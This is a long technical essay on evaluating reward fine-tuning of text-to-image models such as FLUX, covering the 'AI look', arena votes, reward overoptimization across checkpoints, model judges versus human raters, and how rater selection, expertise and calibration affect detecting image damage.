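Frequent users of image generators often complain about a recognisable "AI look", with waxy skin, soft textures and too much colour. Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, and the image-tool company Krea developed FLUX.1 Krea [dev] to avoid this look and released it on 31 July 2025 (The Decoder, *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*). A developer answering questions about the release on Hacker News wrote that the AI look, such as plastic skin, had been the biggest complaint about the FLUX.1 models.

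Krea's explanation is that the usual preference data mixes the tastes of too many people. The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes the company's example of one user who loves high fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A model could learn to please either user, but one trained on both sets of choices ends up "not biased enough to make either party happy". According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), Krea describes the result as simple symmetric compositions, softened textures and a return to the AI look.

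A public vote could reward this compromise. In a hypothetical vote, half the voters love fashion and half prefer minimalism. They choose among three models, which specialize in fashion photographs, minimalist drawings, and polished, inoffensive pictures.

| Invented example | Fashion lovers | Minimalists | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose polished over fashion | 30% | 95% | 62.5% |
| Choose polished over minimalist | 95% | 30% | 62.5% |
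| Choose fashion over minimalist | 97% | 3% | 50% |

The polished model wins 62.5% of votes against each rival and finishes about 89 points ahead of both. Yet each group prefers the model made for its own taste to the polished one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on all these votes would also push a generator towards the polished style, and the change would register as an improvement in an arena with the same mix of voters.

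Krea and Black Forest Labs replaced the mixture with a deliberately chosen style. The developer on Hacker News attributes the realism to careful selection of both the fine-tuning images and the preference data. Krea says fewer than a million excellent examples were enough. The model therefore reflects the taste of the people who chose the examples, so it won't suit everyone either. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls it "opinionated".

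The argument fits the loss of realism that Shen and colleagues' annotators saw in FLUX.1 after training on HPSv2.1. But it rests on the makers' experience, and they have not published an experiment comparing the same model trained on mixed data and on single-taste data. The look could also come partly from the images used in earlier training.

The argument also doesn't mean that voters always choose glossy images. Black Forest Labs reports that FLUX.1 Krea did better than earlier open models in human preference tests and about as well as its own closed model FLUX1.1 [pro]. People may like natural-looking images just as much, but they can't vote for one if every model in an arena has the AI look. Mannering and colleagues note that most of the open models on Arena's image leaderboard had already gone through some form of preference training.

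### Real prompts, strong opponents and a single question

An arena has advantages over a study with 300 benchmark prompts. People ask for the images they want, including logos, posters and album covers, and no developer can prepare for each request. The fine-tuned model also faces strong opponents. On the leaderboard that Ban and colleagues used, the top Google and ByteDance models scored around 1260, well above any version of FLUX.2-dev. If the fine-tuned model shares a defect with its base, it will probably lose votes to rivals without that defect.

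Uncontrolled prompts also add noise. Arena found that about 15% of its image prompts were unsuitable, such as requests to write a résumé or to edit a picture that the user had not uploaded. When it removed them, strong models went up and weak ones went down. Random votes narrow the gaps between models. If a model wins 60% of sensible votes and 15% of all votes are coin flips, its overall win rate is 58.5%, and its lead shrinks from 70 rating points to 60. Random votes would also make damage from fine-tuning look smaller.

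The mix of prompts also affects the overall rating. About 43% of Arena's image prompts ask for photorealistic or cinematic pictures. A model that drifts towards photorealism loses nothing on those prompts and may even gain, which can mask its loss on storybook prompts.

Ordinary side-by-side studies tend to miss a loss of variety, and it is even harder to see on Arena. Because Arena draws new models after every vote, a visitor rarely sees many images from the same one.

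Arena asks only for an overall vote, so, as is usual with such votes, people can miss flaws in details such as hands, which the site doesn't prompt them to inspect. Other arenas ask for more. *Visual Generation in the New Era* describes one run by Alibaba, where more than 200 evaluators judge general quality, accuracy of the subject, style and variety of photographic perspective. Alibaba's arena reports a model's rating only after the model has been in at least 10,000 comparisons.

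*BAFIS* (2026), a much smaller project, asked visitors in each of 459 battles which image was less biased, which had better quality and which matched the prompt better. FLUX.1-dev came first for quality, ahead of Midjourney v6.1. DALL·E 3's ratings for bias and prompt match agreed with the project's separate analysis of the models' images, but voters rated it below FLUX.1-dev on quality. With only 459 battles spread over several models, the ratings have wide margins of error.

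Ratings also depend on the arena. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs one where it supplies the prompts and asks voters which image reflects the prompt better, a design it introduced in 2024. In June 2026, its *Text to Image Leaderboard* rated the high-quality version of Ideogram 4 at 11 points above FLUX.2-dev, with a margin of ±7. Ban and colleagues' Arena scores put the same two base models 71 points apart. If both sites use the same scale, Ideogram 4 should beat FLUX.2-dev about 52% of the time on Artificial Analysis and 60% on Arena.

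The difference could come from the prompts, the question asked, the voters or how each site ran the models. Whatever the cause, a 69-point gain on Arena may not carry over to another site. Entering the fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard would test this with voters whose choices were not used in the Arena-trained reward.

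## Human judgements at successive points in training

A leaderboard rating or a win rate over the base model describes a single checkpoint, whereas overoptimization concerns how quality changes over the course of training. In the invented run that peaked at step 400, the fine-tuned model beat its base 60% of the time at step 200 and 61% at step 600. Testing only one of these checkpoints would give almost the same result either way, although further training would improve the model at step 200 and damage it at step 600.

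If people prefer the base model's images to the final model's, the team knows that something went wrong during training but not when. To find out, the team needs people to judge images from several checkpoints.

### The precedent from language models

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a curve of this kind for language models that write summaries. The researchers optimized models against an early version of their reward model, some lightly and some heavily. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with reference summaries.

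Labelers judged that light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, their preferences fell short of the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. The same thing happened with ROUGE, an older score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary.

Studies of this kind often measure how far optimization has gone by the KL divergence between the current model and the starting one, not by the number of training steps. How much a model changes per step depends on settings such as the learning rate, so a model at step 160 of one run may have changed more than a model at step 1,000 of another.

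Asking people at every point is expensive, and a later study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced them with a second reward model. As Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a large "gold" reward model labels the data that trains a smaller one. The researchers then optimize against the smaller model and score the results with the gold model. The gold model is much larger so that the smaller one can't fully capture its preferences, just as a reward model can't fully capture the complexity of real human preferences.

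In that experiment the gold score is correct by definition. The smaller model learned from labels based on the gold score, so any difference between the two scores is the smaller model's error. Image researchers have adopted the word "gold" for scores that are not correct by definition.

### Human ratings of image models

The nearest equivalent for images is Xu and colleagues' test of RAFT after each of three rounds of training. RAFT was no better than the base model after the first round and declined from there, so the results showed no peak.

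Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, collected far more human labels, but mostly to test reward models. For these tests, three annotators marked 27,500 images as good or bad matches to their prompts. All the images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 before any fine-tuning.

The team then fine-tuned the generator on several rewards, including its own, TextNorm. For the prompt "two dogs", for example, TextNorm lowers an image's score if the image fits altered prompts such as "three dogs" nearly as well. Three annotators compared the resulting models on 60 sets of four images, with one checkpoint per model.

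Kim and colleagues used the training reward to choose that checkpoint. They counted how many of the fine-tuned model's images outscored the base model's and took the earliest checkpoint at which this count peaked. This rule can end training while the average reward is still rising, which may prevent the worst damage. But it relies on the same score that training exploits, so a flawed reward model can also lead to a bad choice of checkpoint.

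With reinforcement learning, the TextNorm model matched prompts much better than the competing models but lost some image quality. An earlier checkpoint might have had most of the gain without the loss, but ratings from a single point in training can't show whether it did.

The same paper varies the pressure on the images without any training, by generating 16, 64 or 256 images from the base model and keeping the one with the highest reward. When BLIP-2, a general vision-language model, did the scoring, the chosen images got visibly worse as the number grew. Human ratings at each number would give a cheap curve, though a short one. Picking the best of n moves the output by a KL divergence of at most

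ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

which is about 4.5 for n = 256. Fine-tuning can go much further.

### Other reward models as the "gold" score

In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a gold score from HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. They divided each score by the base model's and averaged the three, so the base model scores 1. They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on three different rewards, without a KL penalty.

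| Training reward | Steps | Reward before and after | Gold score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 1,860 | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy of text in the image | 480 | 0.58 → 0.94 | 0.88 |
| PickScore | 1,020 | 21.5 → 23.1 | 1.16 |

The gold score worked as intended on the first two rewards. The paper also plots a gold score during training, using PickScore alone for these two tasks, and it falls as the reward rises. Sample images from the text task show lettering taking up more and more of the picture until little else remains.

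Wang and colleagues blame a safeguard that doesn't work properly in flow models. It is supposed to cap how strongly one Flow-GRPO update can favour a well-scored image, but in their measurements the cap never took effect. Their fix raised the final gold score from 0.84 to 0.89 on GenEval and from 0.88 to 0.99 on the text task, with about the same training reward.

Fine-tuning on PickScore raised the gold score by 16%, but the model produced nearly identical faces from different random seeds and distorted body proportions. The gold models share two weaknesses with other held-out scores here: they overlap with PickScore and rate one image at a time.

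In the paper's human study, evaluators compared 100 pairs of images from the original and repaired methods. The study covered GenEval and the text task, where the automatic scores had already fallen, but not PickScore, where the automatic scores did not reflect the damage. Because evaluators compared the two methods with each other, the study does not show how human judgements of either method changed during training.

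### A collapse judged by eye

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, using HPSv2 as the reward. They found that image quality began to collapse around step 160, with severe oversaturation, while the reward kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the images degraded more slowly, becoming unnaturally dark.

Both changes were found by looking at sample images. This is good enough for detecting a sudden collapse into garish colour, which few people would dispute, but less reliable for a gradual darkening, which has no clear starting point. Someone who knows that an image comes from late in training may also see damage sooner than a blind rater would.

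The held-out scores gave little warning:

| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | LAION aesthetic | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 | 62.9 |
| Trained on HPSv2 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 | 59.3 |
| Trained on UnifiedReward | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 | 67.3 |

Only GenEval fell, and only for the model trained on HPSv2. All four scores rose for the model whose images gradually darkened. The paper doesn't give the training step for the models in this table, so the scores for the HPSv2-trained model may come from before its collapse. A table with one row per checkpoint would have shown whether the scores fell as the images got worse.

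Wang and colleagues also suggest why the turn can come quickly. Flow-GRPO divides each image's score by the spread within its group, so the size of the gaps between scores no longer matters. Two images with scores of 0.300 and 0.301 get advantages of −1 and +1, just as they would with scores of 0.2 and 0.3. When the images in a group look alike, training amplifies differences that may only be quirks of the reward model. Wang and colleagues instead compare the images in pairs and reward each for its share of wins, which avoided the visible drift.

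### Eight scores at once

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on four rewards for about 3,000 steps and plotted eight scores during training, more than any other study covered here. Four of the scores measure taste or image quality, three measure the match to the prompt, and UnifiedReward measures both.

Models trained on an object detector kept getting better at showing the right objects, but their aesthetic and image quality scores fell. Models trained on HPSv2 did roughly the opposite. UnifiedReward scores did not rise consistently under any reward. Combining HPSv2 with the object detector gave steadier, smaller gains.

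With eight curves, the location of the turning point depends on which curve is used as a proxy for human judgement. An HPSv2 run looks healthy by the aesthetic score but damaged from early on by the object detector, and neither curve shows how much users would mind. Human ratings collected during training could have shown which curve was closer to people's judgements, but Hong and colleagues did not collect any.

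The plots also show the HPSv2 run only up to step 1,200, because the values begin to collapse shortly afterwards. A short series of human ratings on either side of that step would have shown whether people noticed problems in the images before the scores fell.

### A model judge at five checkpoints

Ban and colleagues ran the experiment most similar to the summary experiment, but used a vision-language model instead of the labelers. They saved checkpoints 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 of each run. For 1,000 prompts, Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each checkpoint's image with the base model's, once in each order. A checkpoint got a full win if Gemini chose its image both times and half a win if Gemini chose it only once.

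Two of the runs on FLUX.2-dev used only a preference reward. Their rewards kept rising, but their win rates soon levelled off and then fell. The run trained on the Arena votes peaked at 50.7% (95% interval 48.0% to 53.3%). The PickScore run peaked at 46.1% and was below 50% from the first checkpoint tested, so any improvement in its images was lost before step 30.

The judge also recorded separate winners for faithfulness and overall quality, and these followed different curves. In the run trained on Arena votes, aesthetics stayed at or above the base model's level, while faithfulness dropped below 50% and kept falling. A series of human judgements would therefore also need a separate question for each quality, because one can start to decline while another is still improving.

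The timing also depends on the training prompts. Ban and colleagues report that quality declined faster when they trained on unfiltered prompts with the same reward. They ran each recipe with one random seed, so even a precisely measured curve might look different if someone repeated the training.

### How well model judges match people

A model judge can compare thousands of images overnight, and fatigue doesn't affect its judgements between the first checkpoint and the last. It can replace human raters if its choices match theirs often enough.

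*Pref-GRPO* compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers with those of five human annotators on 400 yes/no questions about whether an image met one requirement of its prompt. Gemini gave the majority's answer 83% of the time. Agreement was highest on style, at 90%, and lowest on logical reasoning and on prompts that combine several concepts, at 79%. These questions were about content, and agreement may well be lower when judging which of two images is nicer.

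Random mistakes by a judge would flatten the win-rate curve. Suppose a judge picks the image that people prefer in 83% of comparisons and its errors are random. If a model's win rate falls from 60% to 55% when people judge, it falls from 56.6% to 53.3% with this judge. The decline is a third smaller but still detectable with enough comparisons.

Systematic mistakes are worse because more comparisons don't help. If the judge likes the same gloss as the reward model, its curve can keep rising after people's has turned. Ban and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.4, judge the images as well, and the two judges sometimes disagreed about whether training had helped at all:

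| Base model and rewards | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, Arena-trained preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev, PickScore only | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram 4, Arena-trained preference, faithfulness and text | 40.1% | 57.9% |
| Ideogram 4, PickScore, faithfulness and text | 52.4% | 45.1% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. For the two FLUX.2-dev runs, the judges' 95% intervals don't overlap. Gemini rated the images worse after training on PickScore alone, while GPT-5.4 rated them about the same or slightly better.

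One possible reason is that Gemini models also wrote the checklists for the faithfulness reward and expanded the prompts before the images were made, so Gemini's criteria for a faithful image shaped both the training and the test. That would fit the result for the main FLUX.2-dev model trained on the Arena reward, which won 64.2% with Gemini as judge and 56.1% with GPT-5.4. It doesn't fit the result for the PickScore version, which did better with GPT-5.4 (61.1%) than with Gemini (58.1%).

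The public votes on Arena provide a rough check on the judges' figures. The table lists these figures beside the win rates expected from the leaderboard, assuming that the models on the site were the ones trained with the Arena reward.

| Model | Public votes | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, Stage 1 | 58.2% | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| FLUX.2-dev, Stage 3 | 59.8% | 66.0% | 57.2% |
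| Ideogram 4, Stage 1 | 52.8% | 55.3% | 62.3% |

Both judges agreed with the voters on the direction of change for all three models. GPT-5.4 was closer to the voters on FLUX.2-dev and Gemini was closer on Ideogram 4, so neither is clearly the better substitute for human voters. But all three models had improved, and the voters never saw the preference-only models, which are the ones that showed a decline and on which the judges disagreed.

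A model judge may do better with narrower questions. When Hong and colleagues trained the larger version of Janus-Pro on HPSv2, the score GPT-4o gave its images for aesthetics rose from 0.55 to 0.65, while the score for realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47.

### What the best checkpoint hides

The main tables in Ban and colleagues' paper give one win rate per run, from whichever of the five checkpoints did best. This is a sensible way to choose a model for release. It is a poor way to describe a training method, as two invented runs show:

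| Checkpoint (invented example) | Win rate, run A | Win rate, run B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 52% | 60% |
| 60 | 57% | 54% |
| 90 | 60% | 45% |
| 120 | 60% | 34% |
| 150 | 59% | 25% |

A results table would list both methods at 60%. Yet someone using method A could stop training at almost any point, while method B ruins the model unless somebody checks it early and often. A model trained with method B for 150 steps would lose three out of four comparisons.

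Even the run trained with extra checks for garbled text and unwanted photorealism may have peaked in this way. In one of the paper's experiments, the team averaged that run's two best checkpoints. The appendix identifies them as 60 and 90, so according to the judge, the model was no longer at its best by checkpoint 120. The drop may be tiny, and the tables don't give its size.

Reporting the best checkpoint also inflates its win rate. If all five checkpoints were exactly as good as the base model, with independent errors the size of those in the preference-only run, the best of the five would score about 51.6% on average. The reported 50.7% is below that, so it is not evidence that preference-only training improved the images at any of the five checkpoints.

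Testing on new prompts removes this inflation. Ban and colleagues tested the chosen checkpoints on 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark that also supplied the judge's instructions. The Stage 1 model's win rate was 56.3% on these prompts and 64.2% on those used to choose the checkpoint. Selection can explain only a percentage point or two of that gap. The team attributes the smaller gains to the new prompts being simpler.

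### How many judgements a decline takes

Cost is the obvious reason to avoid a human series. Suppose a team wants to detect a fall in the win rate over the base model from 60% at one checkpoint to 55% at a later one. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, which statisticians call 80% power. If it compares each checkpoint with the base model, it needs

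judgements per checkpoint = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.55, that is about 1,530 independent judgements per checkpoint, or 3,060 in all.

It is much cheaper to show raters the two checkpoints side by side. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of winning multiply along a chain of comparisons. The earlier checkpoint beats the base model with odds of 1.5 to 1 and the later one with odds of 1.22 to 1. The earlier one should therefore beat the later one with odds of 1.5 ÷ 1.22 = 1.23 to 1, or about 55% of the time. To distinguish a win rate p from 50%, the team needs

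judgements = ( 1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √( p(1 − p) ) )² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

For p = 0.55 this is about 780, a quarter of the earlier total. The saving comes from measuring one noisy win rate instead of the difference between two. Larger declines need far fewer judgements with either design:

| Fall in win rate over the base model | Judgements, both checkpoints against the base | Judgements, checkpoints side by side |
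|---|---|---|
| 60% to 55% | 3,060 | 780 |
| 60% to 50% | 770 | 190 |
| 60% to 40% | 190 | 50 |

At 15 seconds each, 780 judgements take a little over three hours. Ban and colleagues generated 1,152 images in each of 150 rounds of training, about 173,000 per run, so the 1,560 images for this test would add less than 1% to that total. A collapse as severe as the one *Pref-GRPO* reports at step 160 would probably show up within 50 comparisons.

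The 780 judgements are independent, with one vote on each of 780 prompts. If each prompt received five votes, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the team would need about 1,720 votes on about 340 prompts.

The side-by-side design can't show whether either checkpoint is better than the base model, so the team still needs one comparison with the base. Like other indirect comparisons, the calculation also depends on consistent preferences.

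The team must also decide which two checkpoints to compare. They can use a model judge or a small human pilot to estimate where the peak is, provided that the final comparison uses new prompts. Otherwise the score at the apparent peak will be partly due to luck, and the decline after it will look steeper than it is. Raters should see the pairs in random order and without step numbers. If they rate early checkpoints one month and late ones the next, a shift in how they rate can be mistaken for a change in the model.

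## Crowd workers, trained annotators and experts

A worker who clicks through a task in ten seconds supplies less information than a designer who zooms in on the lettering, but sample-size formulas treat their votes as equally informative. The choice of raters affects both how much damage a study can detect and whose idea of damage it measures.

### Who the raters are

The cheapest raters are an open crowd, meaning anyone with an account on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or any visitor to a public arena. Researchers ask them for a quick preference or grade and collect enough answers to average out the careless ones. Many teams first screen the crowd, for example by work record or with a short test. Some companies keep their own pool. In *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* (2025), 60 people from an internal crowdsourcing pool compared pairs of images, with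 two or three ratings per pair on average.

Trained annotators work from detailed instructions and usually judge several qualities separately, as the assessors employed by Startsev and colleagues did. Researchers hire designers, artists and photographers for their visual expertise, and often ask them to explain their choices.

Colleagues and friends are easy to recruit, but there are rarely many of them. *Prompting AI Art* (2023) used ten volunteers to sort images into good and bad, and kept only the images on which all ten agreed. This gives clear examples, but a study of overoptimization also needs the disputed images, because people are likely to disagree about mild damage from overoptimization.

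*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) also used a small panel to check for overoptimization. Eight evaluators judged images for 30 prompts from three models fine-tuned on PickScore, and the paper's own model received 51.4% of their preferences. The paper presents this as a sign that the reward gains are not just overoptimization. But the base model was not an option, so all three fine-tuned models could have been worse than it.

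Readers often cannot tell who the raters were. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers and found human evaluations in 20. Of those 20, 17 did not report where the raters came from, and none reported how well the raters agreed with each other.

The word "expert" is also imprecise. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) used 15 people with professional experience in photography, AI images or judging visual quality. They worked in a laboratory on 4K monitors and handled at most 30 images a day to avoid fatigue. They earned about $10 an hour, roughly what Otani and colleagues paid crowd workers.

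### What screening changes

Otani and colleagues also tested how much the choice of crowd workers matters. They built 200 image-caption pairs from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Half the pairs used the real photograph, and the other half used an image that Stable Diffusion generated from the caption. Three workers rated each pair from 1 to 5 on realism and faithfulness, for $0.04 a task.

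The team published the same task four times on the same day, each time with different entry requirements. All workers had to be over 18 and willing to see offensive content. The other filters were:

- **Experience:** more than 5,000 completed tasks, at least 99% of them approved.
- **Location:** an English-speaking country.
- **Skill test:** three simple questions about image quality and matching text to images.
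- **Master:** a status that Amazon gives to workers it considers good, by criteria it does not fully disclose.

| Filters | Alpha, realism | Alpha, faithfulness | Median seconds per task | Realism, Stable Diffusion | Realism, real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 | 0.97 |
| Experience, location | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 | 1.60 |
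| Experience, location, skill test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 | 1.61 |
| Master | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 | 1.93 |

Workers selected only by the experience filter barely agreed with one another and rated the realism of Stable Diffusion's images 3.81. Masters took twice as long, agreed far more often and rated the same images 2.65. Ratings of real photographs fell only slightly, from 4.78 to 4.58, so the gap between real and generated images doubled from 0.97 to 1.93.

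Otani and colleagues suspect that the fastest group was not paying attention. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose that half of the first group's ratings were automatic fives and the other half matched the Masters' ratings. The average realism grades would then be

Stable Diffusion: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2.65 = 3.83

real photographs: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4.58 = 4.79

The actual figures were 3.81 and 4.78. The same assumption predicts faithfulness grades of 4.59 and 4.91, and the actual ones were 4.63 and 4.94. Very lenient workers could produce a similar pattern, so this doesn't prove that half the answers were automatic. It does show that careless answers can look like approval rather than random noise.

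This is a serious problem for an overoptimization check, which must detect a gap in ratings between flawed and sound images. If fine-tuning lowers realism by 0.4 points and half the ratings are automatic fives, the study will measure a drop of 0.2. Detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many ratings, if the spread of ratings is the same. In a side-by-side study, raters who click at random also make the damage look smaller, as random votes do in an arena.

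The experiment also suggests that images with obvious flaws test attention better than real photographs do, because a worker who always answers five will get the flawed images wrong. The careless group gave real photographs an average of 4.78, so a team that mixed in only photographs would have concluded that these workers were paying attention.

Adding the location filter made the largest difference to agreement on realism, although workers can get around it by disguising their location. The skill test improved agreement on faithfulness but not on realism, and it slowed data collection because fewer workers qualified. Master status worked best, but it exists only on Amazon's site. Each combination was tried only once, so small differences, such as that between 0.39 and 0.37, mean little.

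Careful, well-educated raters can still disagree when the rating scale is vague. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* used six annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning. When they graded realism and freedom from artifacts from 1 to 5, their alpha was 0.39, the same as for the workers whom Otani and colleagues filtered by experience and location. The match is partly a coincidence, since the two studies used different images.

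### What professional designers add

Two studies from 2026 measured how much professional designers agree about generated images. One of them, *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), recruited ten designers with four to ten years of experience. The designers compared posters, logos, flyers and similar work from four current models, including FLUX.2 max and GPT Image 1.5.

Five designers judged aesthetics and the other five judged fidelity to a written description, a split that reduces the halo effect. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts. For each prompt, the designers compared all six possible pairs of images, and the team turned their choices into a ranking.

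The table gives the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two designers and the chance that they agree on a given pair, which is (1 + tau) ÷ 2.

| Criterion | Group | Rank correlation | Agreement on a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested text is present and correct | Fidelity | 0.224 | 61% |
| Spatial accuracy | Fidelity | 0.182 | 59% |
| Overall preference | Fidelity | 0.163 | 58% |
| Overall preference | Aesthetics | 0.159 | 58% |
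| Mood and tone | Aesthetics | 0.147 | 57% |
| Colour accuracy | Fidelity | 0.144 | 57% |
| Visual hierarchy | Aesthetics | 0.128 | 56% |
| Typographic craft | Aesthetics | 0.119 | 56% |
| Colour harmony | Aesthetics | 0.103 | 55% |

The designers agreed slightly more often than chance on every criterion. They agreed most about whether the requested text was there and correctly spelled, and least about whether the colours went well together. The two groups were about equally consistent in their overall preferences, so the difference between criteria probably isn't due to one group being more careful.

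For comparison, Zhu and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.302 for HPSv2's annotators ranking images from that dataset's four best generators. This doesn't show that designers are less consistent than other raters, because the images were different. Current generators may also be closer in quality than the older ones were.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the designers fell into groups with opposing tastes. They counted cycles, in which the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random votes would produce a cycle for about 21% of prompts, but the designers' votes produced one for 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. They conclude that there were no such groups, but the test can't rule out two opposing groups. If three designers share one taste and two share the opposite taste, the three win every vote and no cycle can occur.

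The designers' choices also had little relation to the automatic scores. HPSv2.1 matched the majority choice of the five designers on 54.3% of pairs, PickScore on 52.2% and the LAION predictor on 49.9%, where guessing would give 50%. A single designer agreed with the majority 74% of the time, partly because the majority included that designer's own vote. The scores were built for other kinds of image, so they may match designers' choices better on photographs. Still, designers supply information that the common training rewards largely lack, which makes their judgments useful for checking those rewards.

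The designers were less consistent at reporting faults. In the two overall-preference tasks, they also marked each image for hallucinations, meaning content that the prompt did not call for. One designer found a major hallucination in 3% of images and another in 26%. If different people rated the base model and the fine-tuned model, a difference of that size between raters could hide the effect of training or create a false one. Each rater should therefore judge images from both models.

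The other study, *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), collected about 15,000 judgements from 28 professionals in 13 countries. The material included advertising and brand images as well as videos, web pages and desktop apps. The professionals compared outputs in pairs, graded them on faithfulness, usability and visual appeal, and explained their choices in writing.

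The reviewers agreed more about faithfulness than about visual appeal. They also tended to agree when text was illegible or the layout was broken. They judged technically acceptable images mostly by personal taste. One reviewer called an advertising image by FLUX.2 pro "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

Agreement among reviewers also depended on the stage of the work. It was measured with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For advertising images, W rose from 0.345 for first ideas to 0.436 for mock-ups and 0.549 for nearly finished designs. The share of comments that mentioned typography rose from 3% to about 34% over the same stages. For web pages, W fell from 0.484 to 0.333. By the last stage all the pages worked, so reviewers chose between them on taste.

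Both studies recruited through Contra, a network of freelance creatives, and share some authors, so they are not fully independent. Neither compared a model before and after reward fine-tuning. The pattern still matters for such a comparison, because designers are likely to agree about some typical signs of overoptimization and disagree about others. They would probably agree about nonsense letters on a napkin, but may well disagree about slightly stronger colour or a glossier finish. Nobody is likely to defend the garish images of a complete collapse.

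Krea objects to mixing many people's tastes, as quoted in *the rise of opinionated models*. But it considers large and diverse data helpful for text, anatomy and structure, where there is a right answer. The same reasoning suggests averaging experts' answers about faults, but reporting the spread of their answers about taste.

Designers cost more than crowd workers but are still affordable for a small study. *TASTE* paid its designers about $90 an hour for a total of about 145 hours, or roughly $13,000 for 21,600 comparisons (60 cents each). Otani and colleagues paid crowd workers 5 cents to grade an image on two questions in their main study. At the designers' rate, the 780 comparisons needed to detect a fall in win rate from 60% to 55% would cost about $470.

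Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DesignTaste*, called evaluation by designers "subjective and costly" and instead used a model to grade both generated and award-winning posters. The model gave all six generators higher marks for visual organization than it gave the award winners. Without designers' grades for the same posters, we can't tell whether the generators were better or the model scores tidy layouts higher.

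### Calibration by experts

In Shen and colleagues' study of six versions of FLUX.1, three domain experts trained and calibrated ten annotators, who then graded the images. In calibration, raters typically grade the same practice images and discuss their differences until they use the scale in the same way. The team also had a procedure for resolving conflicting scores and kept reviewing the criteria during the study.

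In *TASTE*, the share of images in which designers saw major faults ranged from 3% to 26%, which is a good argument for calibration. Written instructions alone may not be enough. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) had two annotators, only one of whom had run workshops with community members, apply the same criteria to images of objects such as the Kasavu saree, a garment from Kerala. They agreed on whether a saree had "heavy embellishment", which it should not have, in only 58% of images. Looking at examples together would probably have helped them more than a longer definition.

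Calibration can also teach raters what the researchers think a good image looks like. Shen and colleagues' instructions list some flaws that their own method targets. If the experts also drilled annotators on these flaws, the annotators would agree more and favour the new method more, even if other people didn't mind the flaws. High agreement could therefore reflect a shared bias rather than a shared skill. The same doubt applies to the user study in *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026), whose participants had to compare images on seven criteria drawn from the paper's own "Domain-Expert Agent".

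Calibration can also reduce the independent information in five grades for an image, because annotators may learn to give the same grades or settle their differences together. Raising the correlation between raters from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the design effect for five raters from 2.2 to 3.4. ReFL's drop in excellent overall ratings would then be 2.1 standard errors instead of 2.6, and only just significant.

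Calibration is worthwhile for questions with a right answer, such as whether a hand has six fingers, but riskier for questions of taste. A team can limit the risk by using experts from outside the project and practice images from models that are not in the study. It can also have untrained people rate a sample of the images. If they also mark down the model that the calibrated annotators disliked, the result doesn't depend on the training.

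Teams can sometimes supply the missing knowledge without training anyone. When the annotators for *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* judged landmarks, artistic styles and named characters, they answered "unsure" 63% of the time. With three reference pictures beside the image, that share fell to 2.5%. Teams can also reserve experts for disputed cases. In *TangPoetryBench* (2026), which tests illustrations of Chinese poems, crowd workers gave more than half of the ratings, and experts settled every disagreement about garbled or unwanted text.

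### Experts and ordinary users

Experts notice defects that others miss, but most image generators are meant to please non-experts. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether a flaw that only an art director can see counts as damage.

Some evidence suggests that professionals have stricter standards than non-professionals. *Exploring the Impact of AI-generated Image Tools on Professional and Non-professional Users* (2024) found that professionals were more critical of image quality because they expected more detail and precision. However, that was a survey about tools, and the two groups did not grade the same pictures.

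*Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compares the groups more directly. Professional artists and laypeople generated images and chose the best of four variants each time. Their choices did not differ detectably (p = 0.71), but the four variants were usually almost identical, so experts had few differences to notice.

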